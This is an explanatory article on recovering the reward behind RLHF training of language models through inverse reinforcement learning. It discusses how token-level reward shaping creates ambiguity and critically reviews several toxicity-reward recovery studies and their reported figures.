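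They conclude that observers need assumptions about goals or planning that observation cannot supply, which they call normative assumptions. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, which suggests that they already share some of these assumptions. Asking people what they want helps only if the observer assumes that they know and will answer honestly, which is another normative assumption.

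The theorem is general because it allows every conceivable planner. An observer who accepts only a few, such as the naïve and sophisticated ones, can rule out many goals, but the gym example shows how much ambiguity remains even then. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data and found significant practical difficulties, according to the 2024 paper by Skalse and Abate.

### Shaping in text

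Some of these problems don't arise with language models. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate reward model scores the text and training raises the score. The developers have the reward model, so they can compare a recovered reward with the one used in training. They can also see the probability of every word the language model might write next.

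To treat writing as a decision problem, let the state be the text so far and the action the next token, a word or part of a word. Appending a token to a given text always produces the same new text, so the dynamics are deterministic and successor redistribution adds nothing. Potential shaping changes the cost of appending token a to text s to

c′(s, a) = c(s, a) + Φ(s + a) − Φ(s),

where s + a is the longer text. There is usually no discounting, so over a whole answer the terms cancel and the total changes by

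Φ(finished text) − Φ(prompt).

If Φ is zero on finished texts, every answer to a given prompt changes by the same amount, −Φ(prompt), and their ranking stays the same. The potential of every unfinished text is free, so the costs of individual tokens can vary widely. Suppose the prompt is "Your essay is" and the only real cost is 5 for an insult. Setting Φ to 5 for the text "Your essay is quite" gives:

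| | "quite" | then "weak" | then "stupid" | Total, "quite weak" | Total, "quite stupid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real costs | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Shaped costs | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

An auditor who read the shaped costs would find a penalty for "quite" and none for "stupid", even though the shaped costs lead to the same text as the original costs.

Restricting the cost to states, as AIRL does, cannot remove this ambiguity. Every text has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. The shaping term Φ(s + a) − Φ(s) therefore depends only on the longer text, so a cost on texts can represent any shaping.

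Whole answers are easier to identify. RLHF usually penalises the language model for drifting away from its original version. If training fully optimises a cost with such a penalty of strength λ, the total cost of answer y to prompt x is

C(y) = K(x) − λ log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)],

where π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one and K(x) is an unknown number for each prompt. The totals are therefore known up to one constant per prompt, provided that the training really reached its optimum.

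### Recovering a toxicity objective

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to reconstruct the reward used to make language models less toxic. They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using RLHF with a known toxicity reward. They then fitted a new reward model to good and bad texts with a maximum-margin method. The new reward was a linear function of the base model's internal representation of the text.

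They tested it as a toxicity classifier on 500 sentences from Jigsaw, a set of online comments with human labels. The F1 score combines the share of flagged sentences that belong to a class with the share of that class that the classifier finds:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Toxic continuations before RLHF | After RLHF with the true reward | After RLHF with the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
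| 70 million | 84.15% | 82.36% | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| 410 million | 88.52% | 86.19% | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

The last three columns give the probability of toxic output on a separate set of prompts. Training the smaller model on the recovered reward worked about as well as training it on the true one. The larger model is a weaker test, because RLHF with the true reward had barely reduced its toxicity.

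According to an appendix, the recovered reward for the smaller model correctly classified 99.2% of the harmless test sentences but only 50% of the toxic ones. On a balanced test set, this gives an accuracy of about 75%, not 84%. The training data are a bigger concern. In principle, the good examples come from the language model after RLHF and the bad ones from the model before it. But for the main experiments, Joselowitz and colleagues describe drawing toxic and non-toxic sentences from 1,500 Jigsaw comments, with the aim of learning from "perfect demonstrations". If human labels decided which sentences counted as good, the method would learn to detect toxicity whatever objective the language model had.

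The method produced a different reward model after each of 60 rounds of training. For the smaller language model, eight of these had F1 scores above 80% but very different scales, some with large penalties for toxic text and others with large rewards for harmless text. A reward of −10 for toxic text and 0 for harmless text differs from one of 0 and 10 only by a constant, which has no effect when each prompt gets one answer. All eight also came from the same language model, so their differences are not evidence of different people's preferences. This makes it hard to support Joselowitz and colleagues' view that the ambiguity is "a strength" because it offers several plausible interpretations that reflect the variety of human preferences.

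### Whether the tests could detect shaping

The recovered reward gives one score to a whole text. Any shaping of the individual tokens cancels out in that score, so classification cannot detect it. Retraining can't reliably detect it either, since shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The scores are evidence about which whole texts the training favoured, but not about which words it penalised.

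The remaining constant for each prompt causes the opposite problem, in which the classification test can reject a reward that is right in every respect that affects behaviour. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt doesn't change behaviour, but it can move those scores across the single threshold that the test applies to texts from many contexts.

To detect token-level shaping, a tester would need to change which texts can be final. If a new length limit cut the essay comment off after "quite", its total would be 5 under the shaped costs and 0 under the real ones. The tester could also plant a known cost on particular tokens during training and check whether the method recovers it on those tokens. Without such a test, a token-by-token explanation of what a language model's training penalised has little support, even if the reward classifies finished texts well.

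### Learning from failures

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity. They trained four models of 135 to 410 million parameters to be less toxic, using an existing toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each model family, they collected 20,000 pairs of answers, one from before training and one from after, and treated the later answer as the preferred one. This is closer to real IRL, since the preferences come from the language model's own behaviour.

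Their method concentrates on "failures", the pairs that the current reward model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It adds a second component to the reward, trained only on these pairs, and demands a wider margin between their scores. A variant uses toxicity labels to find the failures. Patel and colleagues compared both versions with standard maximum-margin and maximum-entropy IRL. The results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model are below. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen good text scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one:

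| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Maximum margin, failures found from labels | 0.749 | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from labels | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Maximum margin, failures found from scores | 0.770 | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from scores | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

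The version in the bottom row has the best classification results. Out of 10,000 Jigsaw comments, it correctly classified 1,001 that standard maximum-entropy IRL got wrong, and misclassified 457 that the standard method got right. Rewards from the new method were also better for retraining. A 360-million-parameter model retrained with them had a toxicity rate of about 6%, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the true reward.

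The distances in Patel and colleagues' own table contradict their claim that the version without labels comes closest to the true reward. Both forms of that version are further away than the standard methods, and only the versions with labels are closer. Those labels are outside information about toxicity, and an auditor would not have them without already suspecting that toxicity was the objective.

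Patel and colleagues subtract one overall average from the scores before comparing them, so their distance is also not the STARC distance that ignores shaping. For single answers to prompts, the canonical form described earlier subtracts a separate average for each prompt. This removes the unknown constant, which their version counts as an error.

Their theoretical claim, that the stricter margins shrink the set of feasible rewards, is true, but the margins do not come from new evidence. The method uses the same pairs as before and rejects rewards that separate some of them too narrowly. This can exclude the true reward if the language model's training rewarded two answers almost equally.

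The rejected rewards also return in rescaled form. Suppose a reward separates every pair by at least 0.8, and the new rule requires 1.6 for the failures. Doubling the reward meets that requirement without changing the ranking of any two texts. The maximum-margin version of the theorem doesn't limit the size of the reward, so it removes some scales but no rankings. The smaller set still contains a rescaled copy of every reward in the larger one.

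In practice, no reward fits all 20,000 pairs, and giving the hard pairs more weight changes which reward the method selects. The better classification and retraining results suggest that this weighting is a useful way to select a reward. Like maximum margin in 2000, the method picks one reward despite the ambiguity but does not reduce the ambiguity.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

*IR³* (2026) uses the change between the two language models more directly. It trains a reward network to identify the one answer from the trained model among several from the original. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given answer is the one from the trained model are proportional to π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). With unlimited data, the network's score therefore converges to the logarithm of this ratio plus an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which cancels when the network compares answers. This is the formula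 for C(y) with the sign reversed and λ = 1. *IR³* acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same policy. Like the two toxicity studies, it scores whole answers, so it does not determine the costs of individual tokens.

The ratio measures how training changed the language model, which may differ from what the training rewarded. In the 2024 study, RLHF with the true reward lowered the 410-million-parameter model's toxicity only from 23.65% to 22.16%. A perfect estimate of the ratio for that model would give toxic text only a slight penalty. It could not distinguish a training reward that penalised toxicity slightly from one that penalised it heavily but that training failed to optimise.
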